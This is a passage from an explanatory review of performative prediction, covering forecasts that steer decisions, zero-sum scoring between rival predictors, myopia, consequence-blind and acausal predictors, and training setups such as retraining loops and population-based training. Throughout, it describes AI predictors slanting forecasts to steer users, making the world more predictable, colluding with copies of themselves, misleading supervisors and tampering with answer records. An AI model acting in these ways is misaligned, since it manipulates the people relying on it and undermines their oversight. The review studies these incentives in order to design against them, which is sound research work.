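$$\sum_a d_a \cdot \frac{1}{d_a}\, s(p_a, q_a) = \sum_a s(p_a, q_a).$$

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by changing them, and each forecast counts as if the user were certain to test it. In the example from Othman and Sandholm, honest forecasts now score −1.255 in total and lying about action 1 scores −1.479, whichever action the user is more likely to take.

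Chen and colleagues also prove that no rule can strictly reward honesty about every action unless every action has some chance of being taken. If the user will never take an action, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same score from any report, so no payment can make both prefer to report honestly. This requirement makes the method expensive. If the manager takes the less attractive option one time in a hundred, the score is then multiplied by a hundred, and the possible payment grows without limit as the chance shrinks. The manager also has to hire the worse developer when the lottery picks that developer, which Chen and colleagues concede is not credible.

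The objection is more serious for a powerful predictor, since some of the actions might be catastrophic. Excluding catastrophic actions from the random selection would not help, because the predictor could then avoid being graded on any action by forecasting that it would lead to catastrophe. Hudson adds that a human may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and that training on very rare actions takes enormous amounts of data.

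Sometimes the random trials have already taken place. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) studies yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a pupil graduates, that depend on both the pupil and the school's decision. Given past data in which decisions were assigned at random, its algorithm learns a model that supplies near-optimal decisions for many objectives. These objectives can reward accurate forecasts or good outcomes, so the school can choose openly between forecasting and steering. This works for interventions that schools can try on many pupils, but not for an action that nobody has taken, because there are no past trials to learn from.

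### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson proposed a third solution in December 2024, which needs neither a lottery nor a statement of the user's values. The user consults at least two predictors and grades each one by how much it beats the others. If there are $n$ predictors and the user takes action $a$, predictor $i$ receives

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a),$$

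where $p_{i,a}$ is its forecast for that action. The scores always add up to zero. A more predictable outcome raises every predictor's raw score by the same amount if they all forecast honestly, so the gain cancels. An outcome that is harder to predict cancels in the same way, which means the predictors have no reason to make the world chaotic either.

The user also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. The simplest is to believe whichever forecast makes an action look best. Suppose one predictor again understates the probability for action 1 as 20 per cent, while the other announces the true 50 per cent. The user believes the second forecast and takes action 1. The dishonest predictor scores −0.916 and the honest one −0.693, so the dishonest predictor's net score is −0.223. If both announce 20 per cent, the user takes action 2 and both net scores are zero. Either predictor could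 then gain 0.223 by announcing 50 per cent instead, so the shared false forecast is unstable.

Hudson's main theorem generalises this example. A set of forecasts is an *equilibrium* if no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Under zero-sum scoring and the optimistic rule for disagreements, honest forecasts from all the predictors form an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the user takes the action they would have chosen with full knowledge, and all the predictors forecast its outcome honestly.

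The proof starts by showing that every predictor expects a score of zero in equilibrium, because with two predictors, a loser could copy its rival and score zero. Now suppose that some forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is. The user takes an overrated action, and one of the predictors can forecast its outcome accurately without changing the choice, because the user still believes the more optimistic forecast. The accurate predictor then expects more than zero, which is a contradiction. Suppose instead that a predictor understates how good the best action is. A rival can forecast it accurately, the user takes that action, and the rival again expects more than zero. So in every equilibrium, the user takes the best action and no predictor misstates its outcome.

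Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones, with an optional extra term that depends only on the other predictors' forecasts, can achieve this whatever the user's preferences. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. That follows for predictors that choose forecasts by their expected score, but a predictor that ignores the effects of its announcements might also be honest under an ordinary score. The need for zero-sum scoring therefore depends on the third premise of the argument for steering.

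The main theorem gives predictors no positive reason to be accurate about actions the user rejects, although a rival predictor can exploit a large enough error by getting the user to take the rejected action. The user can get honest forecasts for several actions by choosing at random among those that look acceptable. Unlike the lottery of Chen and colleagues, this never requires taking a terrible action. Another of Hudson's rules has the user take any action on which the predictors disagree. In theory this makes them honest about every action, but in practice the slightest noise in a forecast would leave the user choosing almost at random.

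Vaguely specified actions also give the predictor room to influence choices. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the predictor can still influence which dish they choose. Specifying every dish prevents this but makes the list of actions long. Hudson shows that the diner can repeatedly halve the list by asking what would follow from choosing within each half, so a million options need about 20 comparisons. An even shorter method is to ask a separate predictor which action the diner will end up choosing, then compare that action with all the rest at once.

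### Training predictors to steer, and to stop

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight context variables. A neural network with random settings determined the probability of each outcome, given the context and the action. The simulated user had random preferences and was more likely to take actions whose forecast outcomes it preferred. Hudson trained models to predict the outcome and deliberately passed the training signal through the user's decision, so that each adjustment to a model reflected how changing its forecast would change the user's choice.

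Without any countermeasure, the models learned to steer the user's choice of action. Their accuracy on the actions the user took rose further than under any other method, but their accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. From about that point, the user's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more training pushed it to keep the user away from that action, and the less it gained by correcting the forecast.

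Hudson tried two forms of zero-sum training. One scored the model against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to draw two slightly different forecasts from the same model. With either form, accuracy over all actions and the user's results both kept rising. The differences from models without zero-sum training were statistically significant.

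The effect of the frozen copy follows from a short calculation. Write $s_a$ for the model's expected score on action $a$ and $\bar{s}_a$ for the copy's. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which the expected score rises fastest:

$$\nabla \sum_a d_a (s_a - \bar{s}_a) = \sum_a d_a \nabla s_a + \sum_a (s_a - \bar{s}_a)\nabla d_a.$$

The first sum improves the forecasts, and the second changes the user's choice. Because the copy makes the same forecasts, $s_a - \bar{s}_a$ is zero for every action, so the second sum is zero.

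In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Training against the frozen copy had almost the same effect as blocking the signal through the user's decision, as expected from the calculation. The dropout version removed the steering faster and more completely than blocking the signal, and it left the user better off. Its advantage over the frozen copy was not statistically significant. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains when the user takes the disputed action, which tests the bad forecast.

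These results show that a training signal that rewards steering produces steering, and that zero-sum scoring can remove it. They provide little evidence about whether ordinary training would contain such a signal, because Hudson added it deliberately. Since blocking the signal had nearly the same effect as zero-sum scoring, designers who control the whole training process may not need a second predictor. Zero-sum scoring would matter more for a system that already searches for high-scoring forecasts, which the simulation did not include.

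### When the predictors know different things

Hudson's theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, the expert's trick from the hiring example works again. Suppose two predictors agree that developer B has a 75 per cent chance of finishing on time. Developer A's chance is 70 per cent, but only the first predictor knows this, and the second believes it is 60 per cent. If both report what they believe, the manager hires B and both score zero. If the first predictor instead announces 76 per cent for A, the manager hires A, the worse developer. That forecast is too high but still closer to the truth than the second predictor's, so the first predictor expects to win by 0.012.

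This is easier if the manager averages the forecasts instead of believing the better one. The first predictor can report A honestly at 70 and understate B at 54. A's average is then 65 and B's is 64.5, so the manager hires A, and the predictor gains 0.022 without being scored on its false forecast for B. Hudson proves that averaging works for two predictors with the same knowledge, provided the user's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more predictors, it can fail even under these conditions, because one honest predictor may not outweigh several that understate the best action.

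Using copies of one model reduces the knowledge gap, and the dropout experiment suggests that small differences do little harm. But copies might collude. Two predictors that care only about their scores gain nothing by cooperating, because their scores always sum to zero. Even so, each copy might reason that the other will make the same forecast it does. It would then expect a score of zero for any forecast, true or false, so the scoring would give it no reason to be honest. The proof avoids this problem by treating the rival's forecast as fixed. Predictors that share some further goal could also coordinate on forecasts that serve it, without lowering either one's score.

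The theorem also assumes that a predictor can influence events only through the user's choice. A predictor with other ways to influence events might bring about an outcome its rival considered unlikely, as the traders do in the Predict-O-Matic story.

### Honest forecasts that leave things out

A predictor that controls which outcomes it reports separately can mislead a user even when every probability it gives is correct. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its old software.

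| Outcome | Value to the company | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software has the higher expected value, 7.6 against 7.45. But if the forecast combines the two kinds of failure and the company assumes they are equally likely, the old software appears to be worth 7.1 and the new software about 7.8, so the company switches. Both forecasts of failure, 30 per cent and 25 per cent, are accurate.

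Hudson and colleagues prove that no score for a single predictor can reliably elicit the simplest set of outcomes that still contains everything relevant to the decision. Their solution again uses two predictors. The first proposes a set of outcomes, and the second may split any of them. The first earns between 0 and 1 point for simplicity, but loses four points to the second if a split changes the user's decision. That loss outweighs any gain from simplicity, so the first predictor does best to include every distinction that matters to the decision. A combined version also elicits honest forecasts for the chosen action, but it still requires the two predictors to share the same beliefs.

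In one experiment, a model learned to reveal just enough of a handwritten digit for a second model to recognise it. It revealed 34.9 pixels on average, and the second model was right more than 98.5 per cent of the time. In another experiment, language models chose tests to help a judge decide which of two programs was better. Claude Opus 5 supplied nearly 14 tests when the prompt just asked for some. When the prompt described the scoring mechanism and told the model to maximise its score, it supplied fewer tests, and the judge decided more accurately than with ordinary prompts that asked for brevity and relevance. The researchers also trained eight open models on the mechanism's rewards. After training, six used fewer tests, and only one of the eight became significantly less accurate.

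These tasks are more realistic than the eight-action simulation, but they test whether a model selects the right information, not whether it avoids steering. What the model reveals doesn't change the digit or the programs, so it cannot make them more predictable.

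## Whether caring only about the current forecast removes the problem

Suppose a predictor will make 100 forecasts, each about an event with an even chance of happening. If it reports every chance accurately, its expected total loss is 69.3 nats. Now suppose that misreporting the first chance would make one outcome of each of the other 99 events 90 per cent likely. The misreport adds 0.5 nats to the expected loss on the first forecast, roughly as much as announcing 90 per cent for a fair coin would, but the expected total falls to about 33.4. A predictor that minimises its total loss would therefore misreport the first chance. A myopic predictor would not, because it minimises only the loss on its current forecast, which the misreport increases.

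The predictor will misreport unless it cares almost exclusively about the current forecast. Misreporting improves each later forecast by 0.368, so two later forecasts are enough to outweigh the loss on the current one. With 99 later forecasts, the predictor would still gain from misreporting even if it gave each of them only 1.4 per cent of the weight of the current one.

### What counts as the current forecast

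In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi and Johannes define myopia per forecast. Other writers define it per episode, meaning a stretch of activity whose scores are added together. A predictor that is myopic per episode would make the trade above if all 100 forecasts belonged to one episode. For a language model, the smallest unit is the token, a word or part of a word. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) argues that pretraining does not make models myopic per token, because it rewards calculations at one word that help predict later words. A model may therefore predict an easy word slightly worse while it prepares for a hard one. This does not steer the text, because the later words are already written.

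A predictor that cares only about its current forecast can still care about the distant future. If someone asks it about the year 2050, everything that could affect the answer before then matters to it. Designers could make it care only about the next day, but then it would have no reason to be accurate about anything later, and people would have to build long-range forecasts from a chain of daily ones. Rubi and Johannes are not optimistic about this approach. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* adds that nobody knows what time limit would be long enough for useful work and short enough to prevent deception.

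A far-sighted predictor could also lower its total loss by changing which questions people ask, without making any event more predictable. For example, it might answer questions about elections so badly that people ask it only about tides. If the misreport in the first example led people to ask about 99 events that were already 90/10, the total loss would again be 33.4.

Such a predictor may do best with few questions or with many, depending on a detail of the scoring that makes no difference to any single forecast. Log loss is never negative, so a predictor that minimises its total loss does best if nobody asks it anything again. Suppose instead that each forecast scores one point minus its squared error. An honest forecast then scores 0.75 on average for a 50/50 event and 0.91 for a 90/10 event. A thousand hard questions would add up to 750 points and a hundred easy ones to 91, so this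 predictor does best if people ask it as many questions as possible. Rubi and Johannes consider both kinds of predictor dangerous, because either would give a less accurate forecast now if that changed later questions enough to improve its total score.

Myopia removes these incentives. *MONA* (2025) proves a similar result for systems that act in many steps. If training rewards each action only for its immediate result and for a supervisor's approval, the system has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the current step, including by misleading the supervisor. Likewise, a myopic predictor still has an incentive to influence the event it is currently forecasting.

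### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

Rubi and Johannes give an example in which announcing an 80 per cent chance of an event makes the chance 80 per cent, and announcing 30 per cent makes it 30 per cent. The expected log losses are 0.500 and 0.611, so a myopic predictor that minimises its expected loss would announce 80 per cent rather than 30. As the bank example showed, it would usually also exaggerate a little.

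A predictor that reports the probability it believes has no preference between the two answers. Rubi and Johannes think training is more likely to produce this kind of predictor than one that minimises its loss. Both must estimate the probabilities, but the loss minimiser must also calculate what to announce, and this extra step never improves the score on historical data. This is a reason to expect honest reporting, but it doesn't determine which of the two honest answers the predictor would give.

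They also expect self-fulfilling forecasts to predict outcomes that the people hearing them like, because people who learn that their plan will end badly usually change it, which makes the forecast false. But this protection fails when each person gains by responding to bad news in a way that harms everyone. For example, investors who hear that prices will fall have a reason to sell, which pushes prices down.

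A myopic predictor might also keep trying to make its forecast come true after announcing it. This depends on whether its goal is to give the best forecast it can at the time or to have that forecast turn out right. A predictor with the second goal would use any later opportunity to influence the outcome. Training on historical data offers no such opportunities, so both kinds of predictor get the same score.

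Some researchers would not let the predictor choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each come true if announced. The paper proposes that the oracle report a range fixed by a rule that people choose in advance. In simple cases, the range runs from the chance of success if the oracle gave no answer to the self-fulfilling value that repeated questioning would reach from there. If the startup would have a 50 per cent chance without an answer, and investors' reactions to lower forecasts would reduce it, the range is 10 to 50 per cent. This range omits 80 and 90 per cent, so the paper also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling value, but that range is wider and less informative. *Safety from Honesty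 in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead leaves the choice to explicit criteria outside the predictor, which people can audit.

### Ignoring the effects of the forecast

Rubi and Johannes would prefer predictors to be *consequence-blind*, a stronger property than myopia. A consequence-blind predictor ignores what announcing a forecast will cause when it chooses one. It treats the rest of the world as fixed, so only one forecast counts as correct and it gains nothing by steering.

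They equate this property with following *lonely causal decision theory*, which *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* introduced. Ordinary causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. An agent following the lonely version calculates those effects as if its action could not influence other agents' decisions or its own later ones, and uses a fixed estimate for each of those decisions. Forecasts change events mainly by changing what their readers do, so a predictor that treats its readers' decisions as fixed calculates that its forecasts cannot steer events.

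In the bank example, suppose the predictor assumes that depositors will behave as if they had heard a forecast of 50 per cent. By the formula used earlier, the chance of a run is then 47.6 per cent, so the predictor announces 47.6. Depositors react to that figure, and the true chance becomes 44.6 per cent. The forecast is three points too high, but the predictor didn't choose it for its effect. A consequence-blind predictor can still change the world, and it can be less accurate than one that accounts for its influence.

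The method requires the predictor to recognise which parts of the world are agents. If it represented a depositor as a collection of brain cells, with none marked as an agent, it would treat the depositor's reaction as an ordinary physical effect and could exploit it. Designers would also have to decide whether a trading program that reads forecasts counts as an agent. The method also gives a lonely agent no reason to ask someone to open a door, which is a serious limitation for a general assistant but matters less for a system that only makes forecasts.

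### Coordinating without communicating

A predictor normally uses the same algorithm for all its forecasts, so its choice in one case is evidence about its choices in similar cases, even if none of them affects the others. The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Causal decision theory recommends betrayal. *Evidential decision theory* treats a player's own choice as evidence about the other's, so it recommends cooperating with an exact copy. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor *acausal* if it takes such connections between choices into account.

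*Open Problems in Myopia*, by Xu and Hubinger, shows how a myopic agent, which cares only about the current episode, can still act as if it cared about later ones. The agent can press a button that gives it one point now but takes ten points from it in the next episode. If it reasons causally, it presses the button. But if it expects every earlier version of itself to have chosen as it does, pressing implies a score of minus nine and not pressing implies zero, so it doesn't press.

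A forecaster could face a similar choice. Suppose it announces every month the chance that a bank will fail within a year, so eleven earlier forecasts are always unresolved. Slanting this month's forecast would lower that forecast's score by 0.1 nats but could help the earlier ones come true. A causal, myopic predictor has no reason to do this. An acausal one might reason that if it slants this forecast, the next eleven will be slanted to help this one come true. If that later slanting would turn a 50/50 event into a 90/10 one, slanting now improves this forecast's expected score as long as it raises the chance of the later slanting by more than about 27 percentage points.

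The scheme is harder to sustain when it needs many participants. If each later forecast independently has a 95 per cent chance of following the pattern, the chance that all eleven follow it is 57 per cent, but the chance that 99 would all follow it is less than 1 per cent. The predictor must also be unable to see in advance whether the help will arrive, because otherwise it would learn nothing new from its own choice.

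Some language models already reason in this way when a prompt invites it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, then had them play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six always betrayed at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity but never at 100. The models cooperated less in a game with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues also cite a 2026 evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory.

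These experiments show that language models can use the reasoning that would undo myopia, but not that predictors use it when forecasting. The researchers stated the similarity outright, and two models responded even to scores that represented random noise, which suggests the prompt's wording accounts for some of the effect.

Xu and Hubinger suggest designing a "dumb" decision theory under which an agent always betrays copies of itself and ignores any doubt about which episode it is in. An agent with that doubt would have a selfish reason to protect later episodes, since it might be in one. Causal decision theory meets several of their requirements, but an agent that follows it can gain by rewriting itself into one that cooperates. Lonely causal decision theory removes that motive, because the agent ignores its influence on its own later decisions.

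### Whether a predictor must recognise itself

To steer the world on purpose, a predictor seems to need to know which object in the world is itself. Soon after Demski published the Predict-O-Matic story, John Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* that a predictor might not know this. The machine could know that a device called Predict-O-Matic exists and treat it like any other object. Predicting the device's next answer in detail would require simulating a machine that was simulating itself, and so on without end, so the machine would probably use a rough model instead. Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of how such a machine could go wrong.

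Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. A machine that knows how the device makes predictions, and makes its own the same way, would store the same information twice. Using one copy for both purposes would be simpler, and the machine would then in effect recognise itself. Maxwell answered that machines do not automatically know how they work, just as having a brain does not make someone a neuroscientist. Lukas Finnveden said that training favours versions that find self-fulfilling answers if the machine learns from events that its own forecasts have influenced. He agreed that a machine probably would not look for such answers if it learned from a fixed dataset and then stopped learning.

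Vanessa Kosoy gave an example that doesn't require self-recognition. Suppose that predicting A makes A happen 99 per cent of the time, and predicting B makes B happen every time. The learner doesn't model the effects of its predictions, and it predicts each outcome as often as it has seen it happen. If it starts by predicting each half the time, B happens 50.5 per cent of the time, so it predicts B slightly more often, and eventually it predicts only B. The outcome is then perfectly predictable, although the learner never compared A with B or selected a prediction for its effects.

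A commenter called Bunthut won the prize for a case in which the machine's rough model of itself comes true. Suppose that, according to this model, the machine always gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. When asked a question, the machine works out which answer the model predicts and gives it. The answer proves correct, which confirms the model. Many other models would confirm themselves equally well, and accuracy doesn't favor this one over them, so the example shows that a harmful pattern could persist, but not that one is likely to start.

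Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes other ways self-fulfilling forecasts could arise. A machine might treat some predictor, itself or another, as always right, and revise its forecast until it is consistent with that assumption. People might also ask the same question repeatedly, each time giving the machine its previous answer. In the election example, the answers would approach 60 per cent. Two predictors that read each other's forecasts could converge in the same way.

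None of these routes involves choosing an answer for the score it would get. In the bank example, repeated revision ends at 10 per cent if it starts anywhere below 60, and at 90 per cent if it starts between 60 and 90. These routes therefore make self-fulfilling forecasts more likely without giving the predictor a general preference for a predictable world.

*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (Byrnes, 2019) describes how a bias towards predictable outcomes could arise by mistake. In its example, a system trained to fill in missing words has to name a promising material for solar cells, and its operators then give it articles about the material it names. The system is choosing between pyrite and hematite, and the articles about hematite are clearer. If it picks the answer that fits best into a longer story, it may choose hematite because the articles that follow will be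 easier to predict.

A commenter called interstice objected that this would be a reasoning error. If the system answers "pyrite", articles about pyrite are certain to follow, however strange each one is, so their strangeness is no evidence against the answer. Byrnes agreed but expected that practical systems, which rely on rules of thumb, would sometimes make the error. For example, suppose pyrite has a 60 per cent chance of being the right answer and could be followed by any of 1,000 equally likely articles, while hematite has a 40 per cent chance and could be followed by any of only 100. Each combination of hematite and an article then has a probability of 0.4 per cent, against 0.06 per cent for each combination with pyrite, so a system that outputs the most likely complete text says hematite. As interstice noted, this problem disappears if the system picks texts at random according to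 their probabilities, because it then says pyrite 60 per cent of the time.

### How likely myopia is

Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, asks why a learning system would fit its beliefs to the world without also fitting the world to its beliefs. Suppose a neural network answers one question slightly worse in a way that makes a later question easier. The good result on the later question strengthens the parts of the network that produced the later answer, but not the parts that made the question easier. Training weakens the latter because they made the first answer worse. On this account, ordinary training tends to make predictors myopic without designers having to add myopia.

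Demski notes that caring only about the current forecast may not remove the problem if the same parts of the network both make a question easier and answer it, as an inner optimiser could. An inner optimiser could also answer myopically during training while having longer-term aims. In the comments, Wei Dai added that a myopic system might still tamper with the record of the correct answer to the current question, and Demski agreed that myopia might be the weaker property. Some systems trained on myopic objectives have also learned to act for later gains.

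Rubi and Johannes conclude that myopia is probably necessary for a safe oracle and may be close to sufficient, depending on how dangerous the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts is. They find it plausible that many training procedures produce myopia by default, but they know of no way to make it more likely or to check for it. They think a predictor blind to both its causal and its acausal influence is unlikely to arise by default. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes pretraining on human text as consequence-blind. This is compatible with Rubi and Johannes's view, because it concerns what training rewards, while they are discussing what the trained system does later.

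## What the training process rewards

Training adjusts a model based on its grades, so it can reward steering only if some of those grades depend on how the model's forecasts affected the world. The biased coin from earlier shows how much the training method matters. It lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the model in use forecasts 50 per cent, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a point. Four ways of training a model on this coin with squared error lead to the following forecasts.

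| How developers train the model | Final forecast of heads | True chance after release |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on records from before its release | 70% | 74% |
| Repeatedly, on outcomes that earlier versions shaped | 75% | 75% |
| By following the forecast's own effect on the loss | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| By keeping whichever released model had the lowest loss | 83.3%, if a candidate makes that forecast | 76.7% |

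### Records that the forecast cannot change

In the simplest case, such as pretraining, developers collect records, train the model on them and stop. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes current AI methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

Gradient descent follows the slope of the expected squared error, $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, with respect to the forecast $p$. The true chance $q$ is fixed, so the slope is $2(p-q)$, which is zero when the forecast equals the true chance. The term that steering would lower, $q(1-q)$, doesn't affect the slope. A predictable document produces a lower loss than a surprising one, but the model can't change the document.

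Training on existing records never rewards a model for steering the world, however much influence the model will have once people use it. This is true even when the records describe forecasts and their consequences. A model may learn from old newspapers that alarming forecasts set off bank runs, which it would need to know in order to steer, but it gets no reward for using that knowledge to steer.

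### Retraining on outcomes that earlier forecasts shaped

Many predictors meet the consequences of their forecasts later, when their owners retrain them on new data. A lender that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely, and the next version of the model learns from the loans that resulted. In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, analysed this loop as *repeated risk minimisation*. If $\theta_t$ is the model in use in round $t$, the next model is

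$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

Here $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on a case $Z$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ is the distribution of cases that arises while people use $\theta_t$. The rule picks the model with the lowest average loss on those cases. It treats this distribution as fixed, even though the new model will change it again. If the models converge, the final model is the best one for the data it helps to produce, a condition called *performative stability*. When the model is flexible enough to match the true chance in every case, a stable model's forecasts are self-fulfilling.

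The coin settles quickly. Starting from 50 per cent, the forecasts are 70, 74, 74.8 and 74.96, and each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 75. The general theorem uses three numbers. The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the distribution moves when the model changes by one unit. The number $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. If

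$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For squared error on a single forecast, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition is that one extra point in the forecast moves the true chance by less than one point. For the coin, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

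When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In the 2020 paper's example, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. If the loss is linear in the forecast, retraining can jump between two extremes however weakly people respond, because even a slight imbalance in the data makes an extreme forecast the best one. The earlier bank example also fails the condition, because when the forecast is near 50 per cent, raising it by one point raises the true chance of a run by about 1.24 points. Retraining does settle in this case, but at 10 or 90 per cent depending on the starting forecast, as repeated revision did.

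This procedure makes the coin more predictable only because the coin follows its forecast. It doesn't favour a forecast for making outcomes predictable. If each extra point in the forecast instead lowered the chance of heads by a fifth of a point, retraining would settle at 66.7 per cent. The final loss would be 0.222, which is higher than 0.210, the lowest possible loss on a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. People who treat forecasts as suggestions resemble the first coin. If someone asks a machine what they will do next and then often does it, their behaviour becomes a little more regular each time, and the retrained machine predicts the more regular behaviour.

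Retraining also treats the selection of cases in the data as fixed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes lending records that include only the applicants whom an earlier model approved. If a model wrongly rejects a group of people, the records therefore never include the repayments that would correct the error. In what the review calls a sampling feedback loop, a model's decisions shrink some groups from round to round, in extreme cases until they disappear from the training data. If those groups were hard to predict, the average loss falls, even though the training never compared one population with another.

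Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it generates never give a reason to revise it. They add that those data generally don't show how a different model would perform after release. The records from a coin under a 75 per cent forecast are consistent with that forecast being correct, but they don't show that announcing 83.3 per cent would produce a lower loss. To find that out, someone has to try other forecasts or work out how people would respond to them.

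When influence is weak, the two forecasts differ only slightly. The 2020 paper proves that every stable model lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every score-maximising one, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A model can therefore make a forecast close to the one a deliberate steerer would have chosen, even if nobody rewarded it for steering.

### Training through the forecast's own effect

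A developer can also let the training take account of what the forecast causes, as Hudson did on purpose in the simulation with eight actions. If $f(p)$ is the true chance after an announcement of $p$, the slope of the expected squared error becomes

$$2\big(p - f(p)\big) + f'(p)(1 - 2p).$$

The first term, which treats the outcome as given, is zero at a self-fulfilling forecast. The second term is the reward for steering. When people follow the forecast, so that $f'(p)$ is positive, this term makes forecasts above one half higher and forecasts below one half lower. Developers can remove the second term by having the software treat the outcome as a constant. Training then leads to self-fulfilling forecasts, as Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

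In the bank example, the second term can determine whether there is a run. Suppose a model starts by announcing a 55 per cent chance of one. If training follows only the first term in small steps, the forecast falls to 10 per cent. With the same score and starting point, training that follows both terms raises the forecast to 100 per cent and the true chance of a run to almost 95 per cent.

For the coin whose chance of heads falls as the forecast rises, the second term has the opposite effect. The model settles on a forecast of 64.3 per cent heads when the true chance is 67.1 per cent. It understates the chance because a higher forecast would make the coin fairer and so harder to predict.

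A model can receive this signal even if nobody knows the formula $f(p)$. Reinforcement learning needs only the reward, because it works by trying different outputs and making the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is an accuracy score that arrives after people have acted on the forecast, it includes the forecast's effect. Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their colleagues noted in 2020 that any performative prediction problem can be restated as a reinforcement learning problem.

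The signal may be weak, however. A learner that compares announcements of 75 and 83.3 per cent for the original coin must detect a difference of about 0.004 in a loss that typically varies by more than 0.2 from one toss to the next. It would need about 29,000 tosses under each forecast for the expected difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for distinguishing a real difference from chance. At the bank, where forecasts have more influence, comparing an announcement of 100 per cent with an honest 90 would take about 340 trials of each. A learner is therefore most likely to discover steering where its forecasts have large effects and it makes many similar forecasts.

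### Keeping the model that scored best

Developers usually train several versions of a model, compare them and keep the best. This kind of slower selection process around ordinary training is called an *outer loop*, and what it rewards depends on how the developers compare the versions.

Suppose developers test two models of the coin on last month's records. The model that forecasts 70 per cent has a lower loss than the one that forecasts 83.3 per cent. But if they release each model to its own group of users and compare the losses a month later, the second model has the lower loss. Choosing between models this way selects for steering, even if the ordinary training of each model never does.

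Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) published the first experimental tests of this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if it does adopt it. For example, a recommender may have an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict, while its training method keeps that incentive hidden. They were concerned that a developer could reveal the incentive by changing the training method, without changing how performance is scored.

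In their first test, a model with no inputs repeatedly predicts two numbers. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first normally varies too, but it is exactly zero at the next step if the model's latest prediction for the second number was above 0.5. Raising that prediction from zero to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it eliminates the first number's variance at the next step. A far-sighted learner would therefore make the higher prediction whenever that variance is above 0.25.

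Ordinary gradient descent almost never made the trade. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. It also varies settings such as the training step size. With large populations, the learners often made the trade. When a learner's second prediction rises above 0.5 by chance, its later loss falls, and the outer loop is likely to copy it. Learners made the trade more often when populations were larger, because these contain more such outliers, and when intervals were shorter, because the outer loop then has more opportunities to copy them.

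Population-based training gives selection unusually strong control because it copies the trained model many times in one run, whereas many outer loops only choose settings for the next run. An outer loop that chose just the step size could favour steering only through the step size's effect on what the model learns.

### A short-sighted learner that cooperates with itself

In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round depends on its current move and its previous one.

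| Previous move | Reward for betraying now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayed | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Betrayal always earns half a point more than cooperation in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Constant cooperation so earns 0 per round, and constant betrayal earns −0.5. The experimenters set the learner's weight on future rewards to zero, so the intended behaviour is betrayal. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it behaves as if it were giving up reward now to get more in later rounds.

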